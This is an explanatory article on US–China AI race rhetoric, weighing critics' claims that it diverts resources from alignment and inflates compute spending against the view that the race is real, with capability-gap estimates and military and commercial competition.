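# AI Arms-Race Rhetoric and Its Effects on Alignment Work and Computing Investment

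## What AI race rhetoric is and what it is accused of

AI race rhetoric is public talk that presents the development of artificial intelligence (AI) as a contest one side must win, usually the United States against China. American politicians, company leaders and investors have spoken this way since about 2017, and by 2025 the White House had put the race in the title of its national AI plan. Critics say this talk draws money, time and attention away from making AI systems safe, and helps companies and officials justify enormous spending on chips and data centers. Others answer that the race is real and that people who speak of it are only describing it.

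The dispute is hard to settle because race rhetoric and rivalry usually occur together. A company that hurries because it fears a competitor will often also talk publicly about that competitor, so an observer can attribute the hurry to either the fear or the rhetoric.

### Rhetoric, race dynamics and arms races

Race rhetoric is what people say about an AI race. It differs from race dynamics, the incentives that make rivals speed up because others may get ahead, which exist whatever anyone says. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks et al., 2023) describes how governments and companies feel that they must build and deploy AI quickly to keep their positions, and how each acts in its own short-term interest, with a collective result that is worse for everyone.

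Race rhetoric can exist without a race, and a race can exist without the rhetoric. In 2017 Sam Altman, a co-founder of the AI company OpenAI, warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said that his company would need billions of dollars of public money to match it. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means an AI able to do most cognitive tasks at least as well as people.) One official later concluded that the claim was only a "sales pitch", according to *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a critical history in the online AI publication Transformer. If the official was right, Altman was describing a race that did not exist. Conversely, two American developers could each drop two weeks of testing because they suspect that the other will release a stronger model next month, even if neither chief executive mentions a race, China or winning.

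An arms race, more narrowly, is a build-up in which each side adds military capability in response to the other. James Lewis, writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), lists the standard cases: the naval rivalry between Britain and its European competitors from the late nineteenth century, the rearmament of the 1930s, and the nuclear build-up of the 1950s and 1960s. In each case, an observer could see who led by counting battleships or missiles. Lewis thinks the label does not fit AI, which is a software tool that dozens of private companies build for profit. The best measures of success are therefore revenue and market share, as in ordinary commercial competition. His objection covers most AI development but probably not all of it, since armies also buy AI. *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, a 2023 editorial in Nature, held that an arms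 race in AI-powered military technology was already under way.

The word "race" implies a finish line, even without "arms" in front of it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, include a finish line in their definition of a race and point out that nobody speaks of a GDP race. The only finish line they find plausible for AI is a system that gives its owner a decisive strategic advantage. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined this term in 2014, and here it means a lead large enough to let its holder lastingly dominate all rivals. Without such a finish line, *Against racing to AGI* argues, coming second would be much less frightening. A country that got a good AI system six months late would suffer about as much as if it had got any other useful technology six months late.

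The rhetoric is said to affect both alignment and compute. Alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers and users intend. It overlaps with safety practice, which here means what a developer does to limit harm from its models (testing, safeguards, release decisions, written commitments). But a company can cut its testing period without changing its alignment research, so evidence about one is not automatically evidence about the other. Compute means the chips, data centers and power that developers use to train and run AI models.

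### From the Chinese plan to "whoever wins AI wins"

Chronologies of AI race rhetoric usually start with the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which China's State Council released on July 20, 2017. In DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), the council calls AI "a new focus of international competition" and aims to build a "first-mover advantage". It wants Chinese AI to keep pace with the advanced level elsewhere by 2020 and some of it to lead the world by 2025. By 2030, it wants China to be "the world's primary AI innovation center", with a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion RMB.

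So competitive language about AI was not an American invention. But the rest of the document is less combative than its reputation suggests. It acknowledges that China lacks original results in basic theory and high-end chips. Much of it covers industry, an aging population and public services, and it tells officials to minimize risk and keep AI development "safe, reliable, and controllable". Its description of international competition names no single opponent, only "the world's major developed countries". The document alone does not show what Chinese policy has aimed at since then.

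Americans noticed the 2030 target, and Transformer traces the fear of losing an AI race to China back to this plan. Soon afterward, the defense contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS said in a sponsored article in *The Atlantic* that the United States was "at the precipice of another defining moment in history." In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, told senators that restricting American work on technologies such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. A year later Defense Secretary Mark Esper cited China's ambitions when he asked technology companies to work with the military.

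The first full statement by an official body came in 2021, from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a bipartisan group of 15 technologists, executives, academics and security officials. Its chair was Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and its vice chair was Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense. In *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, Schmidt and Work told Americans that the country was "not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era" and that "we must win the AI competition" with China. They put the cost at $40 billion for federal AI research, which they called a modest down payment, perhaps $35 billion for chip factories, and "hundreds of billions in federal spending in the coming years". They also wrote that countries should race together where AI serves goals such as finding vaccines, an exception that later versions of the rhetoric mostly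 lack.

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, discussion turned to AGI. Transformer describes three ideas that spread among policy people in Washington: AGI was near, it would arrive suddenly, and whoever got there first would gain lasting dominance. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, combined them in his 2024 essay "Situational Awareness", where he wrote that "the free world's very survival is at stake" and called for a trillion-dollar build-out of compute and energy. Werner (2024), in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, observed that within about two years the leading AI developers had gone from describing AI as a project for the benefit of humanity to describing it as a contest between nations. Her main example is a *Washington Post* article by Altman, who in 2023 had still presented AI as a project for everyone.

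In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, took up the same ideas. The top recommendation of its 32 was a "Manhattan Project-like program" for "racing to and acquiring" AGI, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site. The commission described AGI as systems that would "usurp the sharpest human minds at every task". As part of the proposal, it wanted Congress to give the executive branch funding and broad authority for multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data center companies, according to a passage quoted in *U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative*, an online discussion of the report. A journalist who writes The Obsolete Newsletter objected the same day that the commission had called for a militarized race on "threadbare evidence".

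The second Trump administration made the race official in July 2025, when it published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan* (White House, 2025). The opening lines, which Asia Times reprinted, describe a race for "global dominance" in AI that the country and its allies must win, just as America won the space race. The plan lists more than 90 federal policy actions under the headings of faster innovation, AI infrastructure, and diplomacy and security.

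The shortest version of the race rhetoric dates from September 2026. On September 12 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called on the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up, and Altman and Elon Musk publicly agreed. The next day reporters at a golf tournament in Ireland asked Trump about it. He said the United States was leading China and added, "I want to keep it that way because whoever wins AI wins," as Superville and Tang (2026) report in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*. He attributed the warnings to unnamed "negative forces". Two weeks later, before a dinner with Amodei, Trump said that only the United States and China were competing and that there was no third place, as the Chinese outlet 长江云新闻 reported in *特朗普：AI 赛道只剩中美对决* (2026). Asked about slowing down, he said his approach was to go all out and win.

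Amodei had used race rhetoric himself, arguing that chip exports should be limited more tightly because China "could surpass us economically and militarily" if it built powerful AI first. A person can believe there is a race and still want to slow it, so using the rhetoric is not a reliable sign of whether someone cares about safety.

Over these nine years, the speakers kept using the word "win" but changed what they meant by it. For Schmidt and Work, winning meant staying ahead of China in a broad technological competition. The 2024 commission wanted the United States to acquire AGI first. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser when the 2025 plan appeared, said that the United States wins if "the world runs on the American technology stack", a goal about exports and market share. Another White House adviser, Sriram Krishnan, called the idea of imminent AGI a distraction. Only the AGI goal has a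 finish line in Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's sense. A government can pursue the others forever without being able to say that it has won.

### The narrative and the race it describes

In November 2017, four months after the Chinese plan, Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge finished *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), which shared the best-paper prize at the conference where they presented it. They assess the risks of "the AI race narrative" alongside those of "an actual competitive race to develop AI". These include corner-cutting on safety and governance and a greater risk of conflict. They say the rhetoric reflected "real shifts in strategy", since industrial research groups were competing for a small pool of researchers and governments were announcing ambitious goals. They also look for other ways to talk about the rush to powerful AI that might encourage collaboration.

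The separation matters because a narrative can do damage even when it is false. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (Hagendorff, 2019), a review of ethical guidelines for AI, states that the race makes technical precautions less likely "whether a mere narrative or a harsh reality". A manager who believes that a rival is three months behind will plan on that basis, whether or not the rival exists, until somebody checks.

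A narrative can also produce the race it describes. Suppose officials in Beijing read that the first country to build AGI will dominate all others for good, and that American leaders intend to be that country. They now have a new reason to speed up, and American officials see the Chinese effort grow and take it as confirmation. Scholars of international relations call this a security dilemma, in which steps that one state takes for its own defense look threatening to another, and the other responds in kind. Werner makes this argument about the AI companies in particular, writing that their intended audience is in Washington but Chinese leaders are listening too. Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* summarizes a stronger claim from a Cambridge essay collection, that the arms-race framing is powerful less because it is accurate than because it can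 become self-fulfilling.

Ó hÉigeartaigh returned to the subject in 2025 with "The Most Dangerous Fiction: The Rhetoric and Reality of the AI Race". By then the rhetoric had a more definite content than in 2017, and he aimed at that content: the story that the United States and China are racing toward a decisive strategic advantage. He takes the story apart into assumptions. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, quote two of them. One is that AI can speed up AI research itself. The other is that beyond a certain point the leader can keep or widen its lead indefinitely. He does not dismiss them, and thinks it "plausible" that AI will at some point reach a stage where a leader could lock in its position. The fiction, for him, is the claim that the two countries are already running for that prize. He calls it dangerous because it distorts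 what policymakers see and because it may bring about the race it invents. His closing line, which Transformer borrows for its own ending, is that "the world should not be lost on the basis of a fiction". (The *Transformer* writer is also his co-author on a related paper, so the article is not independent support for the thesis.)

Amadori and colleagues describe what they call the dominance doctrine, in which AI automates AI research, a small lead grows until nobody can close it, and the leader uses the lead to develop new weapons and defenses that let it disarm everyone else cheaply. Proponents often pass over the doctrine's assumption that the leader stays in control of the system it has built. People who reject that assumption expect roughly the same speed of progress, but they expect the winner to lose control along with everybody else. Whether it makes sense to race for a decisive advantage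 therefore depends on whether the winner will have solved alignment in time, and critics say the race itself makes that less likely.

### The critics' argument in five premises

No single critic states the whole case in one place. Put together from several of them, it runs as follows.

1. **The rhetoric overstates or misdescribes the contest.** Lewis thinks "arms race" is the wrong category for what is mainly business. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, judge that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than people. The Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* grants that competition is real but disputes that the winner takes all, since cheap models follow so closely behind the best ones.

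2. **Belief in a close race makes people trade safety for speed.** Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty Information and Risk in International Technology Races*, describes the choice. A competitor divides its resources between performance, which raises its chance of winning, and safety, which lowers the chance of disaster. If it overestimates its rival, it may put too much into performance. The mistaken belief is enough to raise the risk.

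3. **The rhetoric weakens regulation.** Opponents of a safety rule can say that it would let China win. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told *Transformer* of an "open secret" in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done."

4. **The rhetoric raises spending on compute.** It gives governments a security reason to subsidize or fast-track data centers, and it gives investors a reason to think that the money will keep coming. The 2021 and 2024 commissions both moved directly from the contest with China to requests for large sums.

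5. **Alignment loses money, time or attention as a result.** Developers give it a smaller share of their budgets, shorten the period before release in which they could find problems, or find that nobody in government wants to discuss it.

The last premise is the argument's conclusion, and it depends on some of the other premises more than others. It could hold even if the opening claim is wrong and the contest is as close as the speeches say, because belief in a close contest could still make developers careless. The remedy would then have to go beyond correcting the speeches. If the speeches are false but nobody who runs a laboratory believes them, the harm would have to come through laws and budgets, and the claim about trading safety for speed would no longer apply.

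The accusation is weakest in its step from compute to alignment. Alignment researchers also need chips, and a company whose budget grows tenfold can triple its alignment spending while alignment's share of the budget falls by more than two thirds. Whether that leaves alignment worse off depends on what it needs to succeed. If it needs a certain amount of work before AI reaches a certain level of capability, then the total amount of work and the speed of AI progress both matter, and the share alone settles little. Critics do not always say whether they mean the total, the share or the speed.

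Critics of the rhetoric also disagree about who spreads it. *Nature*'s editors put part of the blame on people who warn of catastrophe. They wrote that the picture of AI as an all-powerful machine makes governments want to have it first, which suits technology companies because it "encourages investment and weakens arguments for regulating the industry". Rendall and colleagues oppose the race because they take that picture seriously, but by *Nature*'s reasoning their warnings could encourage it. The history gives the editors some support, since several of the people and foundations that spread the idea of a decisive AI lead around Washington came to that idea through concern about catastrophic risk.

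### The rival view

The reply to these accusations is that race dynamics exist and the rhetoric describes them. The historian Niall Ferguson, who shows no enthusiasm for racing, makes this argument in a working paper for the Hoover Institution (Ferguson, 2026). He counts two "barely controlled AI races", one among a handful of companies and one between two superpowers, and sees no limits on either except money and physics. *The Great AI Game*, an analysis for the Austrian Institute for International Affairs (oiip), rejects the idea of a single worldwide race in its subtitle, but calls the contest between the United States and China "genuinely first-past-the-post".

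Saying "there is a race" is a claim about incentives. To argue that "we should race", someone must also show that the winner gets a decisive advantage, that others are already racing, and, if the claim is a moral one, that this particular winner would be much better for the world. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen asserted the last part outright when he called Chinese dominance in AI the "single greatest risk". Speakers easily move from describing a race to recommending one, and critics sometimes argue against the recommendation and believe they have refuted the description.

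If the rival view is right, much of the critics' case identifies the wrong cause. Developers would cut testing because a competitor is about to release a model, and investors would pay for data centers because they expect customers. Both would do so even if politicians stopped saying "race." The charge that the speakers profit from what they say does not refute the view either, since a company can use a real race to sell data centers. The philanthropic adviser Founders Pledge notes that states have strong incentives to compete and that actors within those states have incentives to encourage the competition.

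### What evidence would separate the two views

The two sides disagree about what would have happened if the companies, chips, models and rivals had been the same but speakers had described AI as a business, a science or a shared hazard instead of a race. The rhetoric's effect is the difference this would have made to safety practice, regulation and spending. If those outcomes would have been much the same, the rhetoric merely describes the competition.

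Nobody can rerun the last nine years, so the evidence has to come from cases that approximate the test. The change of tone that Werner noticed is an imperfect case because, over the same two years that the companies changed their vocabulary, their models also improved greatly and their competitors multiplied. A shift in their conduct after 2022 could come from any of these three changes.

The change of government in 2025 comes closer, because the policy changed while the rhetoric stayed the same. The Biden administration invoked the race with China to restrict exports of advanced chips. Under Trump, Sacks invoked the same race to argue for selling American hardware as widely as possible. Since the same rhetoric was used to justify opposite policies, it cannot alone explain the choice between them. Beliefs about how near AGI is and the interests of the companies that officials listen to probably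 mattered more. This is evidence against the idea that race rhetoric dictates policy, but it leaves open whether the rhetoric makes every policy aimed at speed easier to pass.

Experiments can isolate the effect of race wording. A researcher gives two randomly chosen groups the same facts about AI, frames them as a race for only one group, and asks both how much regulation or spending they favor. Any gap between the groups comes from the wording. But the people who answer surveys rarely set budgets or release dates. Internal company and government records would be better evidence about the people who do, especially if they showed what reasons decision-makers gave one another and whether a spending plan came before the speech defending it. Rivalry among American companies offers another comparison because it is a race without a foreign enemy. If developers cut corners as readily when competing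 with an American company as with a Chinese one, talk about China is not needed to explain the behavior.

Even with perfect data, the test would miss any effect that rhetoric has on competition itself, because it holds competition constant. The self-fulfilling prophecy works through that effect, which needs separate evidence. Such evidence is hard to find because countries also respond to each other's actions. After the United States restricted chip exports, China limited its own exports of gallium and germanium, two metals that chipmakers need, and in May 2024 it announced a $47.5 billion fund for its chip industry. China would have had reason to do both even if Americans had never described AI as a race.

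A smaller episode comes closer to showing the effect of the rhetoric alone. Samm Sacks was in Shanghai for the World AI Conference in July 2025, just as the White House released its plan "Winning the Race". At one meeting, a Chinese participant brought up the plan's first line, which describes a race for global dominance, and said it made things very hard for the people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails.

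## Whether the United States and China are racing, and toward what

The United States and China may be racing in some areas of AI but not in others. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers from the research organization RAND, cites a count of five races between the two countries alone. Four contests matter most for the argument about rhetoric: the pursuit of AGI, the military use of AI, the spread of AI products at home and abroad, and the competition among American companies. They have different competitors and prizes, and evidence about one is often poor evidence about another. The popularity of a Chinese chatbot, for instance, does little to show whether Beijing is trying to build AGI.

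### The case for a race to AGI

Leopold Aschenbrenner made the fullest case in "Situational Awareness" in June 2024. He expected AI to automate AI research, a process known as an intelligence explosion. He thought the first country to go through it could gain a decisive strategic advantage, perhaps by locating a rival's missile submarines or building an impenetrable missile defense. If that country was a dictatorship, its rule might never end. Aschenbrenner wanted the trillion-dollar build-out because he thought the Chinese Communist Party would recognize the importance of AGI and try to build it first.

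He also presented the race as a way to gain time for alignment work. In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, he writes that with a "healthy lead" the United States could "cash in" part of it to do extra alignment work during the intelligence explosion. Under his plan, Washington would then use its strong position to set up an international safety regime. The idea makes some sense, because a developer that is two years ahead can stop for six months to examine its system, which a developer only two weeks ahead cannot do.

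Rendall and colleagues doubt most of the steps in Aschenbrenner's argument. China would have to watch the American build-up without attacking it, and then either accept American terms or lose its government without more harm than Americans would tolerate. American leaders would have to use their lead to work on safety rather than try to extend it. An American monopoly on superintelligence could also help a would-be dictator in the United States. Aschenbrenner has a financial stake in the build-out. Shortly after his essay appeared, he started a hedge fund. Transformer reports that the fund now manages more than $1.5 billion, mostly in energy companies, chips and data centers.

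Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed a related plan later in 2024, in his essay "Machines of Loving Grace". Under this "entente strategy", which he credited to a RAND draft, a group of allied countries would scale up AI quickly while keeping advanced chips from their rivals. They would offer authoritarian countries a share of AI's economic benefits in return for becoming liberal democracies. Countries that refused would face a superior military equipped with AI. The plan works only if the allies keep their lead long enough to bargain with it.

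Neither plan requires China to be racing today. A government can change its goals in a month, while chip factories and power plants take years to build, so a country that waits for proof of a Chinese AGI program might respond too late. This argument is probably the hardest for critics to answer. On this view, the important fact is that China has developers who could try to build AGI. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all said they want to.

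Chinese developers also copy American models through distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the answers of a stronger one. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of doing this through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges, as Arbel and Tokson recount in *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026). Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in April 2026 that such campaigns are serious but do not fully explain China's progress (*Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, 2026). He pointed out that distillation improves a model only so far and that American researchers recognize real innovations in the Chinese companies' papers. Distillation shows that these companies want to keep up with the frontier, but it could not by itself put them ahead because it requires an existing, stronger model to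 learn from.

### How far behind the Chinese models are

Estimates of the capability gap changed several times in 2026. The longest record comes from Epoch AI, a research group that combines many benchmarks into a single index. On that index, American developers built every model at the frontier from 2023 until at least the spring of 2026. The US government's AI testing center, CAISI, found a similar American lead when it tested DeepSeek V4 in May. DeepSeek had conceded a gap of only three to six months in its technical paper, according to *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, from the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR). The estimates probably differ partly because CAISI included two tests that developers could not have trained on. As The Decoder reports in *China is falling behind in the AI race*, V4 nearly matched the best American models in mathematics but did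 worse in abstract reasoning, cybersecurity and software development.

The gap between American and Chinese AI seemed to close in July, when Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. The model beat the newest systems from Anthropic and OpenAI in a ranking for front-end coding, which is building the parts of a website that users see. Axios announced that *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Bloomberg Intelligence analysts had already measured a gap of 6% in June, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), on the site ChinaTechNews. In October the state-owned newspaper China Daily reported an even smaller gap in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026).

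Government testers found a much larger difference in hacking. *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (UK AISI and CAISI, 2026) describes how British and American institutes asked models to exploit 41 recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The most capable models ran code of their own choosing, the most serious outcome, in 20 cases on average, while Kimi K3 never did. The institutes ran only a few tests, and hacking is only one of many skills, but it matters to armies.

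By December Chinese models had dropped out of the top ten on the index of Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company. The Chinese business site Huxiu, in *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026), reports that the gap between the best American and Chinese models was only 4 points in January. The January and December figures are not strictly comparable, because the index changed in between. It now gives 60% of its weight to non-public questions and 55% to complex tasks that a model carries out as an agent, and Chinese models are weaker at both. But new American models also widened the gap from 12 to 18 points in little more than a month, as the best American score rose by 7 points and the best Chinese score by 1.

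| Period | Source | Chinese model | Distance from the best American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 2023, before Kimi K3 | Epoch AI | Several | 7 months on average (from 4 to 14) |
| May 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 | About 8 months |
| June 2026 | Bloomberg Intelligence | Several | 6% |
| July 2026 | UK AISI and CAISI | Kimi K3 | Step 17 of a 32-step simulated cyberattack, against step 28.5 |
| October 2026 | China Daily | Several | About 3% |
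| December 2026 | Huxiu, from Artificial Analysis | MiniMax-M4 | 18 points (47 against 65) |

Months, percentages and index points do not convert into one another, and a speaker in 2026 could have found a figure to support almost any story. October's 3% figure could be cited as evidence of a neck-and-neck race, and December's 18-point figure as evidence of a comfortable American lead. The fairest reading is that Chinese developers are usually several months behind and sometimes match the leaders on particular tasks, which is close enough for Americans to worry about being overtaken.

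### What the Chinese government wants

Whether the Chinese state is racing to AGI depends on its aims rather than on what companies can do, and its published plans mostly concern other things. Transformer notes that the AI+ Initiative, the most comprehensive statement of national AI strategy, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. It focuses on using AI across industries to raise growth and cope with an aging population. The 15th Five-Year Plan of March 2026 does mention AGI, but only to say that the country will "explore" its "development paths". The state's top planning body has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. The Chinese term for AGI translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which suggests a widely useful tool more than a machine that matches people.

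Chan describes several other races. Chinese companies compete to get more performance out of fewer chips. They compete for adoption, often by publishing their models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) so that anyone can download and adapt them. They also compete to put AI into physical things such as cars, drones and robots. Unitree, a Chinese robot maker, says it built more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Several leading Chinese scientists doubt that larger language models will lead to AGI and think that a general intelligence would need a body.

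Spending also suggests that China is not racing the United States to build AGI. Alibaba plans to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion on AI capital expenditure in 2025. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend a combined $650 billion in 2026. Beijing has also not moved to pool the country's compute, which *Transformer* considers necessary for a serious state-led AGI project.

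China's low investment may reflect constraints rather than a lack of interest in AGI, because Chinese companies have less capital and cannot legally buy the best chips. The lack of centralized compute is better evidence that China is not racing toward AGI, since a government that badly wanted AGI and had few chips would have a strong reason to gather them in one place. China has shown that it can organize such an effort with its drive for a self-sufficient chip industry. Chan calls that drive a "Manhattan Project-like program", the same words that the American commission of 2024 used for its proposed push toward AGI.

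Chinese leaders also talk publicly about losing control of AI. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), collects their statements. In July 2026 Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai that countries must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". A year and a half earlier, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang warned at Davos against "reckless competition among countries". MIRI campaigns for international limits on advanced AI and chose quotations that support its case. A country that is behind also has an interest in asking the country ahead to slow down. The speeches are therefore weak evidence of what China would do if it were ahead, but they show that its top leaders are aware of the loss-of-control problem.

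Rendall and colleagues add that neither country behaves quite as it would in an all-out race. They do not see the secrecy of the nuclear arms race, and the United States has repeatedly loosened its chip controls, for example by allowing Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. A government that believed the first country to reach AGI would rule the world would be very unlikely to sell its rival the chips to build it.

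Some Chinese companies are trying to reach AGI, but there is little sign that their government is too. This could change, and the government could have a secret program that its five-year plans leave out. But "China is racing us to AGI" describes a possible future better than it describes China's public policy up to late 2026.

### Whether a lead in AI lasts

Yonathan Arbel and Matthew Tokson, two American law professors, argue that AI has no finish line, because military and commercial systems keep improving and the loser of one round can win the next. In their view, the only way to win for good would be to disable the competitor permanently, by conquering it, destroying its ability to do AI research or threatening it with annihilation. They think anyone who wants this should say so openly instead of calling it "winning the race".

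They also argue that leads shrink because knowledge leaks. Their main example is o1, which OpenAI released in September 2024 as its first reasoning model, a model that works through a problem at length before answering. Researchers had long speculated that using more computing power while answering would help, but nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the approach would work at scale. OpenAI kept its methods secret, but competitors learned from the release that the approach worked and redirected their efforts toward it. Four months later, DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1.

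Knowledge also spreads in more ordinary ways. In 2017 Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. DeepSeek built smaller versions of R1 on Meta's openly available Llama models, and Meta then reportedly set up teams to work out how DeepSeek had done it. Spies could speed this up, since the most valuable models are stored on private companies' networks.

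Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that some technologies do not spread easily. Only a few countries can build stealth aircraft, and nobody has matched the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. Leads in both have lasted for decades. Arbel and Tokson explain that these technologies depend on factories, huge investment and skills that engineers cannot simply write down, whereas advances in AI spread through papers, public access to models and researchers who change jobs.

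The distinction is useful, but AI and lithography are less separate than Arbel and Tokson suggest, because AI runs on chips made with lithography machines. Chan reports that Chinese factories cannot buy EUV machines and must make advanced chips with older equipment, at high cost and with many defects. A Chinese laboratory can learn within weeks that a method works and still lack the compute to use it at full scale. Huxiu cites an estimate that one leading American laboratory has more than 36 times as much compute as DeepSeek. Events since May have supported both sides. Kimi K3 came out two months after Arbel and Tokson's article and looked like a striking confirmation of the leak. The wider gap in December fits the comparison with lithography better. Huxiu attributes it partly to chip restrictions and partly to American efforts to stop distillation.

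#### The objection from self-improving AI

If AI systems come to do most AI research, the leader's advantage might feed on itself. Arbel and Tokson answer that returns usually diminish. Scaling laws, the measured relations between a model's compute and its performance, show that each equal improvement takes several times as much compute as the last. They expect electricity and industrial capacity to become the bottleneck, and there China is strong. By Chan's figures it added over 540 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025, and in four years it built as much new capacity as the entire American grid has. (Arbel and Tokson write that it did this in 2024 alone, which is too high.)

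How long a lead lasts depends on the shape of the growth curve. Suppose a Chinese laboratory begins the same process of self-improvement seven months after an American one. If capability doubles every seven months in both, the American laboratory always has twice as much. If each doubling takes longer than the one before, the ratio shrinks and the follower catches up in practice. The leader pulls away without limit only if each doubling takes less time than the last. Arbel and Tokson expect growth to slow, while Aschenbrenner expected it to accelerate.

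Nobody has settled which is right, but the question is no longer hypothetical. According to Huxiu, Anthropic's own model now leads 26% of the company's research and development, up from under 1%. CFR suggested in the spring that the gap might be widening because American companies were using AI to speed up the development of their next models. If that is what happened in the autumn, the case against a lasting lead is weaker than it was when Arbel and Tokson wrote. A lead can also be decisive without growing forever, provided it is large enough and lasts long enough for its holder to act on it.

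The political scientist James Fearon, a contributor to the RAND collection, argues that even a country with a huge AI advantage could not safely attack a nuclear-armed rival. It would have to find and destroy nearly all of the rival's nuclear weapons at once, with no way to rehearse the attack in the real world, while the rival used decoys, moved its launchers at random and kept its systems off any network. Rendall and colleagues are less sure, since people cannot easily predict what a far more intelligent system would think of. Fearon's argument seems strong for any AI that people can now describe but weaker for superintelligence, which is what Aschenbrenner had in mind. Another contributor, Karl Mueller, adds that a government might strike first merely because it feared, even groundlessly, that its rival was about to gain such an advantage.

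### Military uses

The military contest is already under way, does not depend on AGI, and has many more than two competitors. oiip describes how Israel's army used an AI system called "The Gospel" to produce around 100 targets a day in Gaza, up from about 50 a year. Before the United States attacked Iran in February 2026, the Pentagon's Maven Smart System helped planners choose more than 1,000 targets within 24 hours. In tests, a cell of 20 people using Maven worked as fast as the 2,000-person cell of the 2003 Iraq war. More than 200 companies in Ukraine work on drones with AI, and some of these drones can lock onto a target and hit it after the pilot loses contact.

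The word "race" has a plain meaning in military AI, where winning means finding and striking targets faster than the enemy does, and a slow army loses battles. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has drawn the conclusion that critics fear, writing in an order on military AI that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (quoted in Arbel and Tokson).

A military lead probably does not last long by itself. Older weapons spread to every country that could build them, and software should spread faster. But a lead could matter a great deal if a war begins while one side has it.

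It is harder to say whether the United States and China are in an arms race in the strict sense. The wars in Ukraine, Gaza and Iran show that armies find AI useful, but not that Washington and Beijing buy it in response to each other. American officials have cited China when asking for money, and the Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Chan says that China's military has long sought to use AI for both attack and defense. So an arms race is at least in the making, though the sums are small. The Pentagon's 2024 request equals about one day of the spending that four American technology companies planned for 2026.

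### Adoption and exports

In the race for adoption, companies compete for users and governments compete to have the world depend on their country's technology. The Trump administration mostly means this race when it speaks of exporting the American "technology stack". China was doing well in it by the spring of 2026. Chan reports that Chinese models had passed American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and that Airbnb's customer service agent relied heavily on Alibaba's Qwen.

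It is less clear which country leads in using AI domestically. China's plans heavily emphasize adoption, but CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* finds that surveys comparing the two countries contradict one another. Even in physical AI, the lead is split. China has the deeper supply chain for robots, while Chan notes that the American companies Waymo and Tesla lead in autonomous driving.

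No country can win this contest permanently, and a lead can disappear quickly. Customers can easily switch models, and Arbel and Tokson see few of the network effects that keep people on one social network because their friends are there. In July the Chinese model Kimi K3 cost 40% less than Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and ranked above it for text. In December OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol cost $1.01 per task on the Artificial Analysis tests, while Zhipu's GLM-5.4 scored 15 points lower and cost $5.08. Chinese AI's price advantage, which many observers had treated as permanent, was largely gone within five months.

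China's advantage in making robots may last longer because it depends on factories and suppliers, which Arbel and Tokson think rivals cannot acquire through leaks.

### The race among American companies

The closest contest at the frontier is between American companies. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google held all ten of the top places on the Artificial Analysis index in early December. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) describes the frontier as largely a contest among these three. Mehran Gul, a technology writer, says that dozens of companies in China build competitive models, including the phone and car maker Xiaomi and the food-delivery company Meituan, and that they compete with one another as fiercely as with foreign rivals.

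For these companies, winning means having the model that customers and investors want this quarter. Leads are short, and a company that expects to lose its place within weeks has a strong reason to hurry. Arbel and Tokson describe laboratories changing places in the rankings every month, and Anthropic replaced its spring flagship, Opus 4.8, with Fable 5 in June.

This matters for the dispute over rhetoric because the speeches usually name China, the more distant rival. An American developer deciding in December 2026 whether to test for another month had more to fear from two companies in its own country than from any in China. The Chinese threat was real, as the July release of Kimi K3 and the stock market shock after DeepSeek's R1 both showed, but the three American companies would still have been racing each other if every Chinese laboratory had closed.

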